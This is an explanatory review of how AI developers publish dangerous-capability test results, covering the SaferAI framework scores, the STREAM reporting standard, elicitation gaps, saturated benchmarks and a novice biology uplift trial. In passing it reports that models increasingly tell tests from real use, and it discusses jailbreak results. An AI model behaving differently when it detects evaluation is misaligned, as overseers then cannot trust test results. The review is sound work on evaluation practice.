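*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, assesses what companies have committed to do. It scores twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every score comes with quotations from the framework and an explanation.

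Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but they are measured against standards from industries with decades of practice in managing risk. A company that combined the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion would score only 54%.

Scores for the transparency of evaluation results ranged much more widely, from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind, which made no commitment to publish results, scored 43%.

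These percentages measure what a framework contains. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and that companies may not do what they have written down. Most companies also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider may never be able to establish that a company broke a commitment.

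Microsoft's framework scored as well as OpenAI's on the transparency of results, but that score rates the company's promises rather than its practice. Microsoft declined to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it. Neither has checked whether Microsoft reports what its framework promises.

### Grading documentation by machine

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring. Their software searches the web for what a company has published on each item in a list, such as a model's training data or its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards). Three language models then label each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority label. It combines the labels into a weighted score out of 100. Grading 50 models cost less than $3.

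xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic came out at about 80%. This is a startling result for xAI, which tied for last place in the Foundation Model Transparency Index with 14 points and got none of that index's five risk indicators. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave it an F overall in 2026.

The Atlas's weights explain part of the gap. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks account for 5 of its 100 points, and cyber risk for another 5. A company that published nothing about either could still score 90%. Refusals, disallowed content, jailbreaks and adversarial robustness together account for 11 points. Mamirov and colleagues note that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, adversarial robustness and dual-use risk.

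The counts also differ because of what the labels mean. A model card can be labelled "detailed" for giving specific test scores even if the company never draws a conclusion from them, as with xAI's card for Grok 4.1. The institute's panellists judged how well xAI manages risk, so they could mark it down for gaps that no item in the Atlas covers.

The assessments also looked at different models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index assessed Grok 3, for which xAI had published no such scores. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents from late 2025, and by then xAI had published the Grok 4.1 card, so some of the increase from 14 points to about 80% may reflect a real improvement.

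The Atlas is still the weakest of these assessments as evidence about any single company. Mamirov and colleagues don't report comparing the software's labels with human judgements. They describe a framework with 23 subsections, but the scoring table lists 36. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on a similar search. For the average company, it found additional information on 13 of the 100 indicators and missed information that people had found on 8. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. Wan and colleagues used the agent to find documents, and people did the scoring.

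A cheap tool is more useful for finding patterns across many models, where errors about single companies matter less. For example, documentation on whether models deceive people lost 148 of a possible 200 points across the 50 models, or about three quarters.

### Google, Meta and IBM in each assessment

The two counts from 2025, three of seven and four of thirteen, agree more closely than they appear to. Both assessors scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and they looked at the same generation of models. Of these six companies, both credited Anthropic and OpenAI, neither credited Meta, xAI or DeepSeek, and they disagreed only on Google. The rest of the difference comes from companies that only one of them scored.

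| Question | Google | Meta | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2025: did it report substantive tests? | Yes (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | No (Llama 4) | Not assessed |
| Wan and colleagues: did it evaluate risks before release and report them on release? | No (Gemini 2.5) | No (Llama 4) | Yes (Granite 3.3) |
| Stelling and colleagues: did it have a framework to score? | Yes | Yes | No |
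| Mamirov and colleagues: do they name it among the companies at about 80%? | No | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 2026: did it publish results with a conclusion about risk? | Yes (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Yes (Muse Spark) | Not assessed |

Google's two results for 2025 probably differ because of timing. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report. A late report can't satisfy an indicator that requires disclosure on release. The Future of Life Institute had no such rule and considered anything published by 24 June. Wan and colleagues don't explain Google's missing point, so this is an inference, but it fits both results.

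The choice of model matters for Google too. The transparency index assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025. That November, Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), written under a framework that covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. An index that assessed Gemini 3 Pro might well have given Google the point. Google published the report even though Google DeepMind's framework contained no commitment to publish results.

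Whether Meta passes depends mostly on the date. Its Llama 4 documentation failed both 2025 counts, but the result changed a year later with Muse Spark. Fortune described the Llama 4 card as similar in length and detail to the one Google eventually published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and experts criticized both. But by the institute's June cut-off, Google had also published cyberattack results, and Meta had not.

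The Atlas put Meta at about 80% even though it reviewed Llama 4, the same model that failed elsewhere. According to Mamirov and colleagues, Meta's documentation emphasizes the model's environmental footprint, fine-tuning and safeguards, among other things. A company can earn many points that way without reporting any results on biological weapons.

Whether IBM counts depends on which companies an assessor includes and on what counts as a risk. IBM passes the transparency index on both risk evaluation and reproducibility, but the scores it gave wouldn't qualify if "risk" meant only large-scale harm. That definition might also exclude AI21 Labs, whose tests Wan and colleagues don't describe. If both were excluded, the count would fall from four of thirteen companies to two, or to three if Google's late report were included.

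### Findings that hold under every definition

In each count, fewer than half of the companies had published results (three of seven and four of thirteen in 2025, and four of nine in 2026). This holds whether or not the assessor requires publication on release, accepts tests for offensive content, or asks for a conclusion about risk. All the assessors chose prominent companies, so the share among all AI developers is presumably lower.

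Anthropic and OpenAI pass every count of results and score well for their written commitments to transparency about results. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral fail every count that includes them. Wan and colleagues also found that none of the three had disclosed what level of risk it would consider unacceptable. Whether Google, Meta and xAI pass depends on the assessor's choices, so a claim about how any of them reports its tests needs to include the model and date.

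No assessment found a leading company whose risk tests outsiders could fully repeat. IBM was the only company to meet the standard for reproducibility, with tests of harmful content on a small model. Publishing everything about tests on the most dangerous subjects would be unwise, but outsiders could check those tests in private. The institute found no such reviews in 2026.

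## What published reports tell the reader and what they leave out

A reader can judge a test without repeating it if the company reports enough about how it ran the test. The most detailed attempt to define "enough" is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard that lists 28 criteria for what companies should include when they report chemical and biological tests.

STREAM applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It doesn't cover red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely, or uplift trials. It also grades only the reporting, not whether the test justifies the company's conclusion. A company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as readers could see that the design was bad.

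### How STREAM works

STREAM grew out of an earlier checklist by one of its authors. Three lead authors independently expanded the checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. Two of the eight authors work at SecureBio, whose tests appear in the reports that STREAM is meant to grade, so they know which details matter but also have a conflict of interest.

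Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a list of further details. A report gets one point if it meets the minimum and includes most of the further details, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and zero otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so a company gets no credit for a detail that appears only in someone else's paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

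The criteria fall into six groups. Under the three criteria on threat relevance, the company should explain which danger the test relates to, print an example question, and state which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. Readers can then check how closely the test relates to the threat and whether a score is evidence for or against the ability. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, imagine a multiple-choice test much easier than real laboratory work. A score below that of science undergraduates would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, but a score above it would be only weak evidence that the model has it.

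Nine criteria cover how the company built and graded the test, though some apply only to human graders and others only to automatic ones. They include the number of questions, the answer format, and who wrote the answer key. The number of questions matters because small tests give imprecise scores. A score of 50% on a 33-question test has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way. If another AI model graded the answers, the company should name it, because researchers have found that models can favour answers written by models from their own family.

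A company should report which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, and what prompts, tools and computing time it used to elicit the model's abilities. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low score means the model lacked the ability, the model refused, or the tester didn't try hard enough. Testing only the version without safeguards can also understate a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals can also damage a model's abilities.

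The three criteria on results call for a suitable summary score, a margin of error with the number of runs, and scores under other test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most useful scores in most cases. The average shows how the model usually performs, and the maximum matters because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer.

For human baselines, the company should report how many people took the test, how it recruited them, how long they had and what resources they could use. A poorly run baseline can make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the experts were rushed or had little reason to try, their scores will be low and the model will beat them easily. A company that has no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

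The last five criteria concern interpretation, and a company can meet them once for the whole report. It should state its conclusion and which tests led to it, what results would have changed that conclusion, how much better the model might perform within months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. These details help readers judge whether the tests could have changed the release decision, which they probably couldn't have if staff got the results the night before the launch.

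### How three reports from 2025 scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who co-wrote the STREAM standard, used it to score OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the results make the industry's reporting look better than it is overall.

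None of the three companies did well. For its best-reported test, OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, but for another test in the same report it met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Anthropic scored low even though its biology and chemistry section for Claude Opus 4 was 16 pages long, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

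Combining the best practices of all three companies would have produced a much better report. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues count in total (presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives), 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report. For example, all three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory problems, but Google DeepMind gave margins of error and no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

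Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test.

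The version of the virology test that OpenAI used also failed to show an improvement in o3. In that version, the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI disclosed which version it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

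No report met any of the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three omissions: example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. The lack of examples matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering bioweapons knowledge and specific steps towards making a weapon. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which are very different abilities.

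These scores depend partly on judgement. Two authors scored most tests independently and settled disagreements with the third, but only one author made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They sent their findings to the companies and considered any objections. The scores also describe spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

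### Two more recent biology sections

TroubleshootingBench, the test of failed experiments in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, is a good candidate for a well-reported test from 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, from November 2025, is a weaker example. The table compares what each company reported with STREAM's six groups. The xAI column includes refusal tests, which STREAM doesn't cover, because they show how the company reports its methods.

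| STREAM group | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (TroubleshootingBench) | xAI, Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | States the skill tested and an indicative threshold of 36.4% | States scores on biology and chemistry questions, including some on failed experiments |
| Test construction | States the 156 questions, who wrote them and that experts reviewed them; omits how it graded the short answers | States that another model graded the refusal test, which used an internal set of single requests |
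| Elicitation | States that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do | States refusal results with and without extended reasoning, and with and without jailbreaks |
| Results | Shows the score in a chart; omits the figure from the text beside it | States refusal results as numbers in a table; omits margins of error from that table |
| Baselines | States that twelve PhD scientists took the test; omits how long they had and whether they could search the web | States other models' scores, and human scores for some tests |
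| Interpretation | States that it treats the model as "High"; omits how much this test counted | Omits any risk level |

OpenAI's account is clearly better on construction and interpretation. It still fails the STREAM criterion, because a company must report the experts' time and resources to earn even half a point. OpenAI could have reported both in a sentence or two.

The most important thing missing from xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 is a risk level. The refusal results can't substitute for one, because the share of harmful requests the model answered (7% with extended reasoning) measures its willingness to help rather than its ability.

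The same results show why STREAM has a criterion on attempts to bypass safeguards. When xAI added a jailbreak, Grok 4.1 answered only 2% of the requests, fewer than without one, even though a jailbreak is supposed to make a model answer more. The model may have identified these jailbreaks as attacks, in which case the 2% is poor evidence of what a more skilled attacker could achieve.

xAI's reporting has since changed. In its card for Grok 4.6, a model from August 2026, xAI lists at least five biology and chemistry tests, each under its own heading. That is a broader and better organized account, although three of the tests start on the same page, which leaves little room for the detail that STREAM requires.

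In the summer of 2025, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index wrote that the reasoning explicitly linking a test to a risk, with its limitations, "is usually absent". The institute advised Anthropic in particular to explain exactly how each test relates to a risk. STREAM's first criterion also addresses how a test relates to a risk.

OpenAI answers part of the complaint in its 2026 system cards by explaining why it tests troubleshooting. Its reason is a hypothesis about novices and laboratory skill, which readers can dispute. It is still unclear how the company gets from a score to a decision, such as the "High" label for GPT-5.5 Instant.

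The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition no longer lists the missing link among its main recommendations for Anthropic, and it praises the elicitation in the company's tests of automated AI research. But it now wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and it asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. The leading companies therefore seem to have improved more at explaining why they run a test than at explaining what they would do about a given score.

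### Late and missing reports

Even a complete report is of limited use if it appears after millions of people have started using the model. In 2025, companies released three prominent models without a report. Most companies then had no deadline for publishing one except their own pledges.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a short model card in April, after Fortune reported that it was missing. The fuller version that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June, about three months after the release. Google said the March version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both explanations rest on the company's own definition of which releases need a report. OpenAI's is easier to defend, because a model weaker than one already tested probably adds little danger, whereas an experimental model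 can do as much harm as a finished one if the public can use it.

The delay for Grok 4 was more serious because of what the tests had found. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that there was still no system card, although xAI claimed to have tested the model internally. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to be transparent about its risk assessments. The company didn't respond when asked whether a card existed.

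xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. In it, xAI names the model's biology capabilities as the area of highest concern and reports that they "significantly exceed human expert baselines". For those six weeks, outsiders had no way to learn this from the company or to ask whether its safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI did better with its main release of autumn 2026. The safety overview in its GPT-6 Astra card begins "Today, we are releasing", so OpenAI evidently wrote the card for launch day. Anthropic had used similar wording that June in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These two examples don't show whether Google or xAI were as prompt.

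OpenAI has added to the Astra card since the launch. On 22 September, it added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. Such updates are welcome, but unless someone has kept the original card, they make it harder to establish what the public knew on the day of release.

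Readers also need to know how long the company had to consider its results, so STREAM includes the time between testing and release. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days. Even a card published promptly on launch day could therefore describe a rushed decision.

### Reasons for leaving things out

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. A test question about making a pathogen more dangerous can point an attacker towards the right method. The prompts that produced a model's best performance could help someone else get the same results, and a description of a successful jailbreak could help people misuse the released model. Published questions can also leak into training data. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, because a technique that raises a score on a biology test might make the model more useful to paying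 customers.

Redaction removes much of the danger of publishing sensitive test questions. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen and the trait blacked out. Readers can still see that the model has to choose genetic targets, write a step-by-step protocol and explain how to verify the result, so the test is about planning rather than recalling facts. OpenAI published redacted questions of this kind in 2024. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example carries much less risk of leaks than publishing the full set. The total score, the margin of error and the number of questions reveal even less.

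Some elicitation details may be too sensitive to publish even with redactions. STREAM allows a company to give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement about them in the report. The company then gets the same credit as for publishing the details. Several companies already share extra information with such institutes. A company can also publish a redacted version of a report, as Anthropic did with its August 2026 Risk Report, which is linked from the card for Claude Fable 5.1.

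When a company redacts its own report, it chooses what to remove, and readers can't tell whether a missing detail was dangerous or embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. There is no evidence that an AI company has done anything comparable with its biology tests, but the Merck case is a reason not to rely on a company's assurance alone. A statement from an outside reviewer is more credible if the reviewer saw the full version and was free to criticize it.

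Secrecy also explains only some of the gaps. It could explain why the 2025 reports lack example questions and elicitation details, but not why the Gemini report lacks human baselines, because Reed and colleagues took those scores from published papers. It also doesn't explain why a company would leave out how many people took a test or how long they had. Time pressure is a more likely reason, since safety teams often write these reports to a commercial schedule. McCaslin and colleagues respond that many of the criteria can be met in a few sentences, and they provide a template.

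Companies have a better reason not to commit in advance to what evidence would change a conclusion. The science of these tests is young, and a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow a rule it wrote before seeing the results. Reed and colleagues accept this, and propose that companies publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk but remain free to revise it. That seems a fair compromise, because a company that departs from its set would have to explain why, and readers could judge the explanation.

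### Evaluation Cards, a different format

STREAM depends on companies filling in a checklist, and similar checklists have had little uptake in the past. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose software that gathers results others have already published and puts them into one standard record. (*Evaluation Cards* is separate from *EvalCards* (2025), a similarly named proposal which points out that the original model card format had no dedicated place for safety tests.)

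The software combines descriptions of tests, records of test runs and information about models, and files each score under a path with up to five levels. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test, refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. The software also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and conflicts between different reporters' scores, and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported each score.

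Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. Most dangerous-capability scores are each reported by only one company, so readers have no second score to compare them with.

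These figures cover AI tests in general, most of which don't involve weapons or cyberattacks. But they suggest that poor reporting is normal across the field, so thin biology sections don't necessarily mean that companies are hiding something about biology in particular.

For dangerous-capability tests, Evaluation Cards could complement STREAM but not replace it. The software can automatically detect, across thousands of models, that a company left out its prompts or computing budget, but it can't recover the missing details. Reuel and colleagues also left out decisions that rarely appear in published documents, such as commitments made before a test began. Readers need that information to judge whether a company chose its standard of danger before or after it saw the score.

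## Whether reported results support the safety conclusions

When a company concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it usually does so because the model scored below some level on a test. The company argues that the test is easier than causing the real harm, so a model that could cause the harm would have scored higher, and that the testers did enough to bring out the model's abilities.

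OpenAI argued this way about GPT-5.5, which it treated as "High" in biology but below "Critical". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the model fell short of preset thresholds on the laboratory and design tests most relevant to "Critical", although it exceeded the baselines on some knowledge tests. The conclusion that GPT-5.5 is below "Critical" follows only if a model at that level would pass those laboratory and design tests.

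A low score is strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would rarely get one. Suppose harmless models always score low, and an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would score low only one time in ten, a low score reduces the chance of danger to about 2%. If a dangerous model would score low half the time, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools, a low score reduces the chance only to about 11%.

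### What a run of failures can show

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the attempts are independent. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With no successes in 10 attempts, the bound is about 26%. With none in 100 attempts it is about 3%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

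Ten failures are therefore weak evidence. Even the 3% bound may not be low enough, because someone who tries 100 times with a 3% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most for cyberattacks, where an attacker can often make many attempts with little effort and see quickly whether one worked. In biology, a wrong protocol can waste weeks of laboratory work, so a low success rate offers more protection.

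The formula also assumes that the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. If the model lacks a tool it needs, 100 failures may provide little more evidence than one. And repeated attempts at one task show little about how the model would do on a different task.

### Why weak elicitation makes the bounds too low

The upper bound applies only to the success rate under the conditions of the test. If the testers used poor prompts or tools, a skilled user might succeed far more often than the bound, and repeating the test with the same poor setup won't reveal this.

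Zach Stein-Perlman runs AISafetyClaims.org, a website that analyses companies' dangerous-capability tests. One of several examples in his June 2025 article, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, is that other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. A margin of error on the original score would not have shown that it could rise so far. With 5 successes in 100 attempts, for example, the 95% upper bound is only about 10%.

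Stein-Perlman adds that Meta was nevertheless right that its model didn't have dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's tests weren't good evidence for this.

The number of attempts a model is allowed can affect its score as much as the tools it is given. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples because companies disclose too little about elicitation for a systematic analysis. The examples show that the error can be very large, but not how common large errors are.

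Testing a model on its own can also understate what a person could do with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general AI systems combined with specialized biological software may have capabilities that don't appear when each is tested alone. OpenAI's protein-design test for GPT-5.5 partly addresses this by letting the model use a computer and a browser.

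Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A low score therefore may not show what a model would do outside the test.

Weak elicitation is much less of a problem when a company concludes that its model may be dangerous. Meta ran its sensitive biology and chemistry tests of Muse Spark on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, and described the results as a lower-bound estimate. Better tools could only have strengthened Meta's conclusion that the model might be dangerous.

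### The step that companies left out

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies didn't explain why their results meant a model was safe. In spring 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which put them just below its "High" threshold. Yet o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and OpenAI considered the fourth close to saturation. Those results hardly rule out a dangerous capability, and OpenAI didn't say what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

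Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended probing by experts, which might support that claim, but published results only from six multiple-choice tests. A multiple-choice score can't show whether a model gives complete instructions.

Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a less capable model could still be dangerous. When reporting on an earlier model, Anthropic had also said that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, was saturated and could no longer be used to rule out danger. It reported results from the same test for the Claude 4 models without repeating or withdrawing that warning.

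The cyber conclusions had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but it didn't define "sufficiently", and its Deep Research system solved 70% of the challenges without internet access. Stein-Perlman did consider Google DeepMind's cyber scores low enough to suggest safety.

One commenter on the post defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or learn on the job, so even an excellent score may be weak evidence of real-world ability. This view is reasonable, but it makes a high-scoring model's safety depend on the gap between the test and real work. The company then has to give evidence of that gap, which Stein-Perlman found missing.

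None of the three companies seems to have replied in the comments. Some later documents address part of the criticism. OpenAI's 2026 system cards, for example, give indicative thresholds for individual biology tests, and Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers more than the model properties described in its system cards. The critique therefore applies best to the reports of spring 2025. Stein-Perlman last updated his website in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

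Overclaiming from narrow tests is common across AI. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of concluding that a system reasons about mathematics like a human expert because it scored well on Mathematical Olympiad problems. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule checked 412 claims in model cards and evaluation reports and rated only 26.3% of the safety claims as well supported. Most of the documents came from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, so that figure is a poor guide to how the largest companies perform.

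### When a test can no longer separate models

As models improve, their scores on a test rise until the test can no longer provide evidence that they lack an ability. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on Cybench. Because Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, this score doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-defended network, but it also provides no evidence that the model couldn't.

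Cybench can't reliably rank the strongest models either. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% on the test, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%. The test showed no difference between the last two, even though the Future of Life Institute describes Mythos as having an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. The model found thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and browser.

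Opus 4.7's slightly lower score is hard to interpret for the same reason. During training, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities. The fall from 100% to 96% might mean that these efforts had a small effect, but Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on only 35 tasks, and in a set that small, four percentage points is one or two tasks.

A company without a test that can rule out danger can still compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Two months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk, partly because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

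Comparisons like these are efficient, and they are sensible if the earlier assessment was sound, but if it was wrong, the new one probably is too. The comparisons also need tests that can still detect differences between strong models, and Cybench no longer detects them.

### From "shown safe" to "cannot rule out"

In 2025, the leading AI companies largely stopped arguing that their best models lacked dangerous biology capabilities. In May, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections. By August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*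 (2025).

Companies have continued to argue this way in 2026, for example about GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark. This argument is better than the one it replaced, because a company that adds protections when it can't rule out danger doesn't need to prove that its tests were difficult enough or its elicitation perfect. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. That counts against Stein-Perlman's doubt, in June 2025, that test results would affect companies' safeguards much.

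The phrase "cannot rule out" can mean anything from slight doubt to near certainty. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2026) proposes separating preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. High scores on question sets would presumably count as screening signals. Readers can't tell from a label such as "High" whether the company has stronger evidence.

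Companies also still use the old argument for their higher thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 falls below its threshold for novel weapons, partly because experts had to give the model "significant guidance" in catastrophic scenarios and partly because it trailed Mythos Preview on two biological design tasks. The need for guidance is relevant evidence, though a more skilled user might need to give less. Trailing Mythos Preview is reassuring only if Mythos Preview was below the threshold. A mistake at this threshold would matter more, because a novel weapon could be harder to defend against than a known one.

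### A laboratory trial with novices

High scores on biology questions don't necessarily mean that a model would help a novice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on this. It reports the largest randomized trial so far of whether AI models help novices do complex biology in a real laboratory. Most of the researchers were at Active Site.

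The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

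The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI access did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

This result leaves open whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

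The individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. A small benefit still seems most likely, and a very large one is unlikely for novices using these models.

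Hong and colleagues chose the models for their performance on tests including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, which companies also use to judge biological risk. High scores on those tests evidently didn't lead to large gains in the lab. One reason may be that experts write the test questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching.

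The trial could also underestimate the danger. The models date from mid-2025 and are more than a year old. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have got more out of the same models, though participants who used AI more didn't do better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. But the researchers also provided a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so the trial doesn't show that a novice could do the whole project alone.

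The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication, which is a potential conflict of interest. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the blind assessment makes it harder for a funder to influence the result.

Trials of planning and computer work have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using AI outperformed both experts and novices with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

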